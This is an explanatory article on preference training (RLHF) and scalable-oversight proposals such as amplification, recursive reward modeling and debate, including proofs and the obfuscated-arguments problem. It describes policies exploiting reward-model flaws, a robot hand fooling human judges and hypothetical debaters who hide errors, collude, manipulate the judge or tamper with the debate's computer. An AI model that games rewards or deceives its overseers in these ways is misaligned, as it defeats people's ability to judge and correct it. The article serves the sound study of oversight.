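# Combining human feedback with other techniques for tasks harder than summarization

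## Preference training on summaries and why harder tasks are different

Preference training fine-tunes a language model on people's choices between its outputs. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such picks to predict which answer a person would choose. The language model then learns, through reinforcement learning, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Most of the literature calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It took its present form in 2017, and had become the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models by the time *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed its weaknesses.

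Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, and writing thousands of good examples by hand is slow. But as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, which is a core intuition for why the method works.

So the method depends on the person's ability to tell which output is better. People can usually do this with a short text, but they may not be able to with a long legal brief, a large change to a program or an answer to an open research question. Researchers have proposed many ways to combine human judgments with other techniques for these tasks, such as splitting the task into parts, having a second AI system criticize the first, staging debates, writing down principles or checking results by program. The purpose of these additions is easiest to see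 from a case in which the plain method worked.

### The recipe

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) applied preference training to summaries of posts from Reddit, a discussion site whose users often append their own short summary, marked "TL;DR". They kept only posts of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They fine-tuned two GPT-3-style language models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, to imitate users' summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The reward model and the policy (the model being trained to choose outputs) both started from the resulting supervised model. The procedure then had three steps, which the team repeated as they collected more labels.

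The researchers first collected comparisons by drawing summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised model and the Reddit users themselves, and sending pairs to hired labelers. Before reading the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean on its own, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would have missed. Then the labeler read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, about 80 contractors did this work and were paid by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they completed. The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

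Next came the reward model. The team took the supervised model, added an output that gives a single number, and trained it to minimize

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -E_{(x,y_0,y_1,i)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is the index, 0 or 1, of the one the labeler chose. $D$ is the set of human judgments, and $E$ is the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives summary $y$ of post $x$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference between two scores into a probability.

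Suppose the chosen summary scores 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person would choose the first is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the predicted chance of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would have changed the scores much more, pushing them toward each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so they have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0.

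In the last step the policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm known as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the policy so that high-scoring summaries became more likely. This ran for a million summaries. The reward was the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}.$$

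The term $\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, assigns to summary $y$ given post $x$; $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)$ is the probability under the supervised model; and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm of their ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the supervised model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its summaries similar to the human-judged text the reward model was trained on.

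For the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, $\beta$ was 0.05 and the divergence reached 14, so the average penalty was 0.7. A score difference of that size moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 67%. A divergence of 14 means that a typical summary was roughly a million times more likely under the policy than under the supervised model ($e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million), though over 48 tokens that is a factor of only about 1.3 per token.

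### What it achieved in 2020

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 70%. Part of that preference was due to length, since labelers tended to like longer summaries and the policies learned to write close to the limit. Statistically correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, labelers gave the larger policy's summaries a perfect score 45% of the time, against 23% for the Reddit users' summaries. The larger policy also produced good summaries of news articles without further training on news.

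The researchers put much of their effort into the labels. In earlier OpenAI work on the same idea, labelers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought mediocre, and the model had learned to write mediocre summaries. This time the researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. On one subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). Across the reward model's whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with one another 72% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

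The result has limits that Stiennon and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Reddit users' summaries are easy to beat. The labelers who judged the final outputs used the same definition of quality that had shaped the reward model, while the supervised baseline could only imitate Reddit users, so part of the gap may reflect which definition each model had the chance to learn. The team also could not afford to spend the same labor on high-quality written examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from comparisons and how much from careful human work of any sort. The project took thousands of labeler hours and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger policy, which was considerable for the time.

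### When the score and the quality part ways

A reward model is an approximation, learned from a limited number of judgments on a narrow range of summaries. To find out how far they could optimize against theirs, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of it with different values of $\beta$, and had labelers compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' judgments diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

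At a divergence of about 250, the summaries had become bizarre, though they still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old wondering whether to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest". Summaries of posts about a landlord, a roommate and a colleague were much the same sentence with different nouns, typically ending in a misspelled and profane plea for help.

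This is over-optimization, which means training so far against an imperfect reward that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert similarly describes a training measure that keeps improving while downstream performance eventually gets worse. Later experiments fitted a law to the curve. Over-optimization happens because every reward model overrates some outputs, and a policy trained to maximize the score will drift toward them.

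The pleas for help may come from a particular error in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and appended the words "What should I do?" The smaller of their final reward models scored the altered version higher about two times in three. Most of the training posts came from forums about relationships, where such a question often belongs in the summary. An early, related reward model presumably had a similar weakness, and a policy optimized hard enough against it would have learned to add such pleas routinely. The larger reward model made this mistake much less often, but it had other weaknesses, including a bias toward longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76%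 of the time.

Anyone who read the summaries could see the failure. The labelers found them terrible, so the researchers chose a gentler setting. If the labelers had been unable to judge the summaries, the researchers would have had only the rising score to go on.

### Why summaries were easy

A post of 512 tokens is around 400 words and takes a minute or two to read, while the summary takes a few seconds. Everything needed to judge the summary is in the post, so a labeler who suspects an invented detail can look back and check. Explaining their motivation, Stiennon and colleagues write that errors in a summary are easy to spot and do little harm, but that they expect errors from more capable systems to be harder to spot and more harmful.

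The task also required few actions from the policy. Each token is an action, and the reward arrives only when the summary is complete. But a summary had at most a few dozen tokens, and the reward covered all of them, so PPO could reinforce the choices that had helped without much difficulty.

Even in summarization, judging got harder as the outputs got better, because the differences between two good summaries are less obvious. Labelers agreed with one another 71% of the time when both summaries in a pair came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but only 60% of the time (plus or minus about six points) when both came from the policy trained on feedback.

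### Four ways a task gets harder

Preference training can fail on harder tasks in at least four ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

Harder tasks may take too long to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the same format, a blind choice between pieces of work, to measure how AI models perform on professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting documents or building spreadsheets. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. At one hour each, a dataset the size of the one for Reddit summaries would need about 65,000 hours, or some 32 years of full-time work, from people whose time is expensive. Lambert already describes a preference-data contract of around $500,000 as a small one. OpenAI's later work on summarizing whole books had the same problem, since a labeler would first have to read the book. Judges who are short of time also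 work less carefully, particularly when paid by the item, and Casper and colleagues note that some now pass the work to a chatbot.

More time does not help a judge who lacks the necessary knowledge. Casper and colleagues class mistakes from haste and inattention as tractable, but they class the inability to evaluate difficult work, even with full information and unlimited time, as a fundamental limit of RLHF. As an example, they cite Perry and colleagues (2022), who found that people overlooked security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced. Knowledge also varies between judges, and each judge knows some parts of a task better than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that the standard algorithms treat all evaluations as draws from the same distribution, so the loss above gives a specialist's verdict and a layman's guess the same weight. The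 GDPval team dealt with this by hiring graders from the occupation in question, which works as long as such people exist and know more than the model does.

Random errors in judging matter less than systematic ones because combining several judgments reduces them. In the Reddit data, taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Averaging does not remove systematic errors that the judges share, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because from that angle it appeared to be grasping. Similarly, a language model can seem right by sounding confident to a reader who cannot check its claims.

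A third difficulty is that the reward may come only after a great many actions. The GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average, some take weeks, and each can involve reading many reference files. A comparison between two finished pieces of work carries at most one bit of information. In the Reddit experiment, that bit covered two summaries of a few dozen tokens. For an AI agent that has opened files, run programs and revised drafts for hours, it covers thousands of decisions, most of them irrelevant to the verdict. Working out which decisions deserve credit is called credit assignment, and it is a separate problem from judging the result. A child can tell who won a chess game, while a strong player may still not know which move lost it. Short work can also be hard to judge, as with a half-page mathematical proof that only a few readers can follow. Ordinary conversation has a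 mild form of the credit assignment problem because, as Lambert observes, labelers usually give a preference only on the final reply.

Finally, competent people may disagree about what is good. Stiennon and colleagues give an example from the Reddit data, a post by a woman nervous about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary captured her general worry but attributed to her a doubt she had never expressed, while the other was accurate but left out most of the point. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second, and it is hard to call either group wrong.

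Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish this from carelessness. Casper and colleagues collect rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects, and the professionals grading GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as contractors comparing Reddit summaries. Two other pieces of evidence help a little. When the OpenAI researchers discussed their comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that discussion can settle much of the disagreement about summaries. On a wider range of requests, though, strong disagreement is common. *HelpSteer2* is a public dataset of 12,000 pairs of answers, each rated by three to five people, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting choices in 24% of them, even after setting aside cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so.

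The loss function does not represent such conflict. If six in ten labelers choose answer A, the loss is smallest when A scores $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ above B, whether everyone leans slightly toward A or the population splits into two camps with firm, opposite views. The policy then gets a higher score by favoring A, so its answers don't reflect the minority's view. Stiennon and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that deciding what makes a good summary was fairly straightforward, but that on questions where people differ, the researchers' own labels should not be the gold standard, and the people a system affects should help define good behavior.

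### The next steps named in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues ended with the problem they most wanted to work on, tasks whose outputs people cannot easily evaluate. They suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate these outputs quickly and accurately. OpenAI's announcement gave the example of questions that would take a person a lot of research to check. Tools could speed up the checking, and human feedback could improve any tools that were themselves machine-learning models, so that people could judge progressively more complicated work. But someone also has to judge these models, and a model trained to please its judge may acquire the same faults as any other policy. The field that studies this problem is called scalable oversight, meaning methods that keep supervision reliable when people can no longer judge outputs unaided.

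They also proposed feedback richer than a choice between two outputs, such as written demonstrations, edits that improve an output, or explanations of why one is better. Casper and colleagues give an example of why a choice alone can mislead. A judge always rates option A at 1. Option B is worth 10, but the judge notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. B's average rating is far higher, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, because a comparison records which option the judge preferred but not by how much. Lambert reports that alternatives to rankings have received much less attention, and that even where labelers mark how strongly they prefer an answer, developers have commonly reduced the mark to a win or loss before training the reward model.

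The evidence on how these suggestions have worked out includes mathematical proofs about idealized judges, training runs with human labels, experiments in which a weak model supervises, developers' accounts of their own methods, and failures in deployed systems. Each kind is best considered separately, because a proof can establish what a method would achieve under its assumptions, but only a trial with people or a deployed system can show whether those assumptions hold.

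## Proposals for extending a human judge's reach, and what theory says of them

Stiennon and colleagues suggested in 2020 that AI systems could help people evaluate difficult outputs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already published three detailed proposals for doing this in 2018. All three rely on the hope that someone who cannot judge a whole answer can still judge small pieces of it, and that a good procedure can combine many such judgments into a reliable verdict on the whole.

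### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier ones. Someone deciding whether a town should replace a bridge, for instance, might ask what repairs would cost, how many vehicles cross it each day and how long the detour would be. Copies of the current model answer these smaller questions, and the person combines their answers. Researchers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, a step called distillation. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model and can take on a harder question.

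Suppose the person asks ten smaller questions each time, and the model starts by imitating one person working alone for a few minutes. After one round it imitates a person with ten such helpers, so its answer represents 11 short pieces of human work. That number rises to 111 after two rounds and 1,111 after three, though nobody has spent more than a few minutes on any one question.

In the published version, the model learns by imitating the combined answers, not from human comparisons. The distillation step can use preference training if the person uses the helpers to compare two answers instead of composing one, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also train a model to imitate how the person splits questions, so the person has to split only a sample of them. Their experiments used algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network,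 and a short program took the person's place.

This works only if a question can be divided into parts that someone can answer without seeing the rest. Checking a tax return can be divided this way, but it is less clear that judging whether a novel is coherent can. Errors must also stay rare. If each small answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong and a conclusion depends on 100 of them, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and the model then trains on that conclusion.

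### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes keeping preference training but giving the human judge AI assistants. Preference training first produces assistants for tasks that people can judge unaided. These assistants then help a person evaluate outputs on a harder task. The person's judgments train a reward model, which trains a policy for that task, and that policy can then help people judge even harder tasks.

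Their example is a fantasy novel. Reading a whole draft to give one piece of feedback is far too slow, but one assistant could summarize the plot, another check the grammar, and a third trace how a character develops. The person reads these reports and decides which of two drafts is better. Preference training therefore happens at every level, and the person always makes the final comparison.

Leike and colleagues assume that models can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating the outcome is easier than producing it. The helpers' tasks must also be easier to judge than the task they help with, or the recursion never reaches a task that a person can judge alone. A helper's flaws also affect the training of the model it helps evaluate. If the plot summarizer regularly leaves contradictions out of its summaries, the novelist policy earns the same reward for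 a contradictory plot as for a sound one.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models give different answers to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which model gave the more truthful and useful information. Asked where someone should go on vacation, one model might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, and only has to decide whether the last point settles the matter.

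The verdict rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, and both models improve by playing against each other, much as chess programs do. The judge's choice is a comparison like the labelers' choice between two summaries, except that the judge has heard each side attack the other. Training takes far more debates than people could judge, so a reward model trained on human verdicts can decide most of them. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, because training rewards the liar if an honest opponent can't find a reply that defeats a false claim.

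### How much an ideal debate could settle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach. A judge working alone can settle problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one adviser supplies a proof for the judge to check, the judge can also settle problems in NP. For example, a very large sudoku grid may be impractical to fill in, but a completed grid is quick to check.

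An opponent who can answer back extends the judge's reach further. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the condition for an answer to be correct as

$$\exists c_1\,\forall c_2\,\exists c_3\cdots\forall c_{2n}:\; v(x,y,c_1,\ldots,c_{2n})=\text{true}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the proposed answer, and $v$ is the judge's verdict on the full exchange. The debater defending $y$ makes the odd-numbered statements $c_1, c_3$ and so on, and the opponent makes the even-numbered ones. The symbols $\exists$ and $\forall$ mean "there is" and "for every". So the defender has a winning strategy, in the same sense as in chess. There is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the defender has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts.

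If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such debates settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Almost all computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has even proved that it is larger than P.

A long calculation helps explain the result. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, disagree about the answer to a 1,024-step calculation, where each step applies a simple rule to a page of figures. The judge has time to carry out only one step. Both debaters accept the starting page, and Alice must say what the page looked like after step 512. Bob disputes the second half of the calculation if he thinks she has that page right, and the first half if he thinks she has it wrong. Alice then describes the page in the middle of the half he chose, and they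 continue in the same way. If Alice made a slip at step 700 and carried it forward, the debate runs as follows.

| Round | Steps in dispute | Alice describes the page after step | Her description | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | right | second |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | wrong | first |
| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | right | second |
| 4 | 641–768 | 704 | wrong | first |
| 5 | 641–704 | 672 | right | second |
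| 6 | 673–704 | 688 | right | second |
| 7 | 689–704 | 696 | right | second |
| 8 | 697–704 | 700 | wrong | first |
| 9 | 697–700 | 698 | right | second |
| 10 | 699–700 | 699 | right | second |

Only step 700 remains, so the judge applies the rule to the page after step 699 and gets a different result from Alice's. Alice could not have avoided this by inventing a page. The disputed stretch always starts from a correct page and ends at a wrong one, so whatever she puts in the middle, one of the two halves also starts correctly and ends wrongly, and Bob picks it. If Alice had been right from the start, Bob would have ended at a correct step whichever halves he chose.

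Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round to the debate. A machine whose memory fits in 300 bits can run for up to $2^{300}$ steps, about $10^{90}$, before it must stop or repeat itself, and 300 rounds would still be enough to find an error. This is essentially why debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. But both debaters would have to know what is in the machine's memory halfway through a calculation that no physical computer could finish, so the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power.

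### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won because he knew every intermediate page. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that real debaters often lack such knowledge, and described what is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can easily produce a long argument that contains an error somewhere, while the honest opponent has no practical way to find it.

Suppose Alice argues that a bridge design is safe by splitting her case into two claims, each of those into two more, and so on for ten levels, ending with 1,024 small claims. One is false, and Alice may not know which. Bob has seen thousands of designs and can tell that this one will fail, but he can't tell from that experience which claim is wrong. At each level he has to guess which half contains the false claim, so his chance of finding it is 1 in 1,024.

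The judge cannot solve this problem by trusting Bob when he says that the argument must be wrong somewhere. An equally long argument for a safe bridge would look the same to the judge, and a dishonest Bob could dismiss it in the same words. The judge would accept dishonest arguments if Bob had to find an error to win, and reject honest ones if he didn't.

Nobody knows how often this would happen in practice. Later scalable oversight experiments have not reported it, but that is only weak reassurance because, according to Irving, they were too underpowered to detect it.

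### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) addresses this problem with a protocol designed so that an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. The protocol applies to questions that a person could in principle settle by following an explicit procedure of manageable length, with human judgments at some of the steps. In the 1,024-step example, Alice and Bob would each carry out the whole calculation, and the judge would check a tiny part of it. The tradeoff is a narrower range of questions, because Alice must be able to write out the procedure. A model that recognizes an unsafe bridge from patterns learned in training may have no such procedure.

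The same researchers tried to widen the range in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones as before. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot find it either, she does not know which of Bob's estimates to challenge.

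The protocol requires stability, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates must not change the conclusion. In the bridge argument, all 1,024 claims must be true. If Bob gives each a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the whole argument has a 36% chance of being right. At 99.99%, the chance is 90%. No judge could reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99%, so the conclusion can't depend on that difference. Irving adds that Alice must herself know how to answer the smaller claims correctly, because otherwise one could use algebra to re-encode any problem so that it had plenty of independent evidence and seemed stable.

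*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler rule, that a debater loses if the opponent can show that their argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose an AI agent has written a social-science paper, and Alice must defend one of its statistical assumptions against Bob. Everyone accepts that the assumption is reasonable if a majority of 99 published studies are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is in fact unreasonable, at most 49 studies can really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are bad. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one-in-four chance of hitting a bad one, without knowing where the problem lies. If Alice had named only 50 studies, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. The rule lets him object to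 the argument's sensitivity instead.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity from the theory of computation called fractional block sensitivity. For an argument with $q$ smaller claims it is

$$\rho=\min_{p_i\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{q}p_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in B}p_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } B .$$

Each $B$ is a set of claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong, and $p_i$ is the weight on claim $i$. With 66 supporting studies, at least 17 must be bad to reverse the majority, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough and $\rho=66/17$, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting studies, each needs a weight of 1, so $\rho=50$. Bob picks claim $i$ with probability $p_i/\rho$, which gives him at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one that Alice answered wrongly.

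The debate then repeats on the chosen claim, down to a depth $d$ at which the judge can decide directly. Bob's chance of exposing a false argument is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would expose a false argument 99% of the time. Checking everything would involve $99^3$ claims, nearly a million. An honest Alice with a robust argument never loses, so the judge can reject her claim after a single loss.

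The new protocol also has stronger guarantees than the prover-estimator protocol, which ensures only that honesty wins on average over a range of questions. Even then, "wins" means that Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy Alice chooses, and that reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Under the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, which is plausible, but their theorem does not cover training.

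Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask the human judge questions can do substantially better. On a problem whose best breakdown has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, finding a flawed claim takes at least on the order of $\rho^d$ queries. For the bridge argument, with two essential claims at each of ten levels, that is $2^{10}$, so the protocol saves nothing. They consider the restriction natural, since one should distrust an argument that depends on all of many imprecise human judgments. That seems right for a literature review, but a program may be secure only if none of its thousand lines has a vulnerability, and an honest debater may have no more robust argument to offer. Doing better on such claims would require knowing something about how people reach their judgments, beyond the answers they give.

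### Whether the debaters can learn to play

Lechner and colleagues argued in November 2026 that this line of work had largely neglected the more basic question of how players would learn a winning strategy. Debate is a training method, but the theory analyzes a game between players who already know the judge, and proving that a winning strategy exists does not show how to find it.

They also doubt that an AI system's advantage over people should be pictured as superior computing power. The extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely accepted hypothesis, holds that a computer, possibly a quantum one, could efficiently simulate any physical machine. An AI system is therefore unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems. When AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, seems to solve an intractable problem, it has probably learned regularities in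 natural proteins. They conclude that learning should be at the center of the theory.

In their model, questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, both debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible standards that includes the judge's, but not which one the judge uses, and they never see the true answer. Their performance is measured by how many wrong answers they propose while learning.

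For some problems, two debaters learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but cannot learn them at all if they compete. A cooperating opponent raises objections in good faith, to lead the judge to the truth. This result is awkward for debate, which makes the models compete in order to avoid relying on their good faith.

Mistaken verdicts do even more damage. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn with $d$ mistakes when the judge is perfect, but on which $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $d\times k$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer in all but $k$ rounds, mistakes need not exceed $k$ by much in the long run. With $d=10$ and 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 rounds, a judge who errs 1% of the time could, ignoring constant factors, leave the debaters wrong 10% of the time.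 These are worst cases built for a proof, and they do not show that typical tasks behave this badly, but they do show that a nearly reliable judge does not always produce a nearly reliable model.

### Vague tasks

All these results assume that each small question has an answer the judge can give. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, who helped invent debate, doubt that research always breaks down into such questions. They examine a plan in which AI agents carry out safety research and produce an overall estimate of whether the next model is safe to deploy. Much of that work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They consider it unclear whether debate, recursive reward modeling or iterated amplification would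 work on such tasks.

Splitting the task may leave pieces that are still vague. For example, an assessor might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model is to the next model. Experts may disagree, and a wrong decision could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this holds for safety research.

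The results for the pieces then have to be combined, which is difficult because their errors are related. Suppose ten studies each triple the odds that the model is safe, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety become $3^{10}$ to 1, about 59,000 to 1. If all ten rest on one questionable assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the model is unsafe. The overall estimate could therefore be badly wrong even if every study were correct on its own terms. Studies can also be dependent as a group when no two of them appear to be, so comparing them in pairs would not uncover every dependence.

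Li and colleagues' rule has the same difficulty. Bob's random check works if the judge recognizes a bad study when Bob presents one. If all 66 studies use a method whose flaw the judge does not understand, the judge approves whichever study Bob picks, and repeating the debate 300 times produces 300 mistaken approvals.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest developing protocols that account for these dependencies. They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new results, chosen so that a second agent can use them to predict the conclusions of the whole. People would then have less to check and combine, though this is so far only a suggestion.

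### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution, defended scalable oversight in a 90-minute discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky is a writer who has argued for two decades that highly capable AI will be extremely hard to control. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the exchange. Irving had earlier told the interviewer Tom Reed that he thought the leading developers' strategy for superintelligent systems was some combination of training a model's character, scalable oversight and a great deal of monitoring. So if scalable oversight fails, the developers lose one of the main parts of their plans.

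Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected the alignment of superhuman systems to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

Two of Yudkowsky's points in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) apply to debate. He argued that a model trained on human ratings learns the raters' systematic errors too. He also expected that setting AI systems against each other would stop working once they were capable enough to reason about each other and coordinate. A related worry is that a debater able to plan ahead would look for any way to win, including manipulating the judge or tampering with the computer that runs the debate. The theorems don't address this worry because they cover only moves within the game.

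The rules of debate are meant to make honesty a winning strategy, even for a model that optimizes only for winning. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, a debater scores better by exposing a collusive partner than by cooperating. This argument against collusion is strongest for systems whose behavior follows the rewards they were trained on. It is weaker in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the systems have come to pursue something else and may put a shared goal above the score.

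Irving does not claim that the method is finished. He has called for more experiments with human participants and for datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, and he endorsed the objection about vague tasks. He appears to regard the missing assumptions as research problems that people can solve in time, while Yudkowsky does not expect existing institutions to solve them, and no theorem about debate can settle that disagreement.

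### What a proof cannot show

Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a model a training reward that matches what people want, if it came with a solution to obfuscated arguments, guarantees about exploration and good human input. Li and colleagues have made progress on obfuscated arguments, at least for arguments that are robust enough. Whether the other two conditions hold is an empirical question about training and people.

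Exploration matters because reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that a model has tried. The theorems describe an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, but training may never reach it. If neither debater has yet found the rebuttal to a persuasive falsehood, the debater arguing for it wins, and training makes the falsehood more common. Many of the theorems also show only that honesty is a winning strategy, so dishonest strategies may win too. Finding out whether training leads to honest play requires training models this way, which several groups have since done.

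Human input matters because a dishonest debater can choose where to put the error. Suppose the judge of the 1,024-step calculation gets 99% of the steps right but always misjudges the same ten. If Alice knows which ten, she can put her false step at one of them and carry the error through to the result. Bob finds the false step in ten rounds and shows it to the judge, but he loses because the judge accepts it. Checking the step again would not help, since the judge's mistake is systematic. More judges would help only if they did not share the mistake, which can only be tested with people.

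## Training on harder tasks with human labels

Starting in 2021, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to extend preference training with paid labelers to summaries of whole novels, answers to questions researched on the web, and worked solutions to math problems. Each project changed what labelers looked at so that they could still judge the output in a reasonable time.

### A tree of summaries

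OpenAI's labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a novel before they could judge a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this by splitting the book. A program cut it into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens each, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined every 10 to 13 neighboring summaries into a new text, which the model summarized in turn, leaving about 20 summaries. Most books needed two more rounds to produce a single summary, so there were typically four levels of summaries. The same GPT-3 model wrote the summaries at every level. For context, its input also included its summaries of earlier text at the same level, as many as fit in its 2,048-token window.

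This is a simple form of iterated amplification in which a program, rather than a person, splits the question. Wu and colleagues did not take the last step of training one model to summarize a book directly.

Labelers worked on one summarization step in the tree at a time. They received the same text as the model and either wrote a summary or chose between the model's summaries. At the bottom level, that text was a passage of the novel, and higher up it was a series of the model's own summaries. Labelers judged each summary only against that text, so someone working near the top could compare three summaries of a long novel in 10 to 15 minutes without reading the book.

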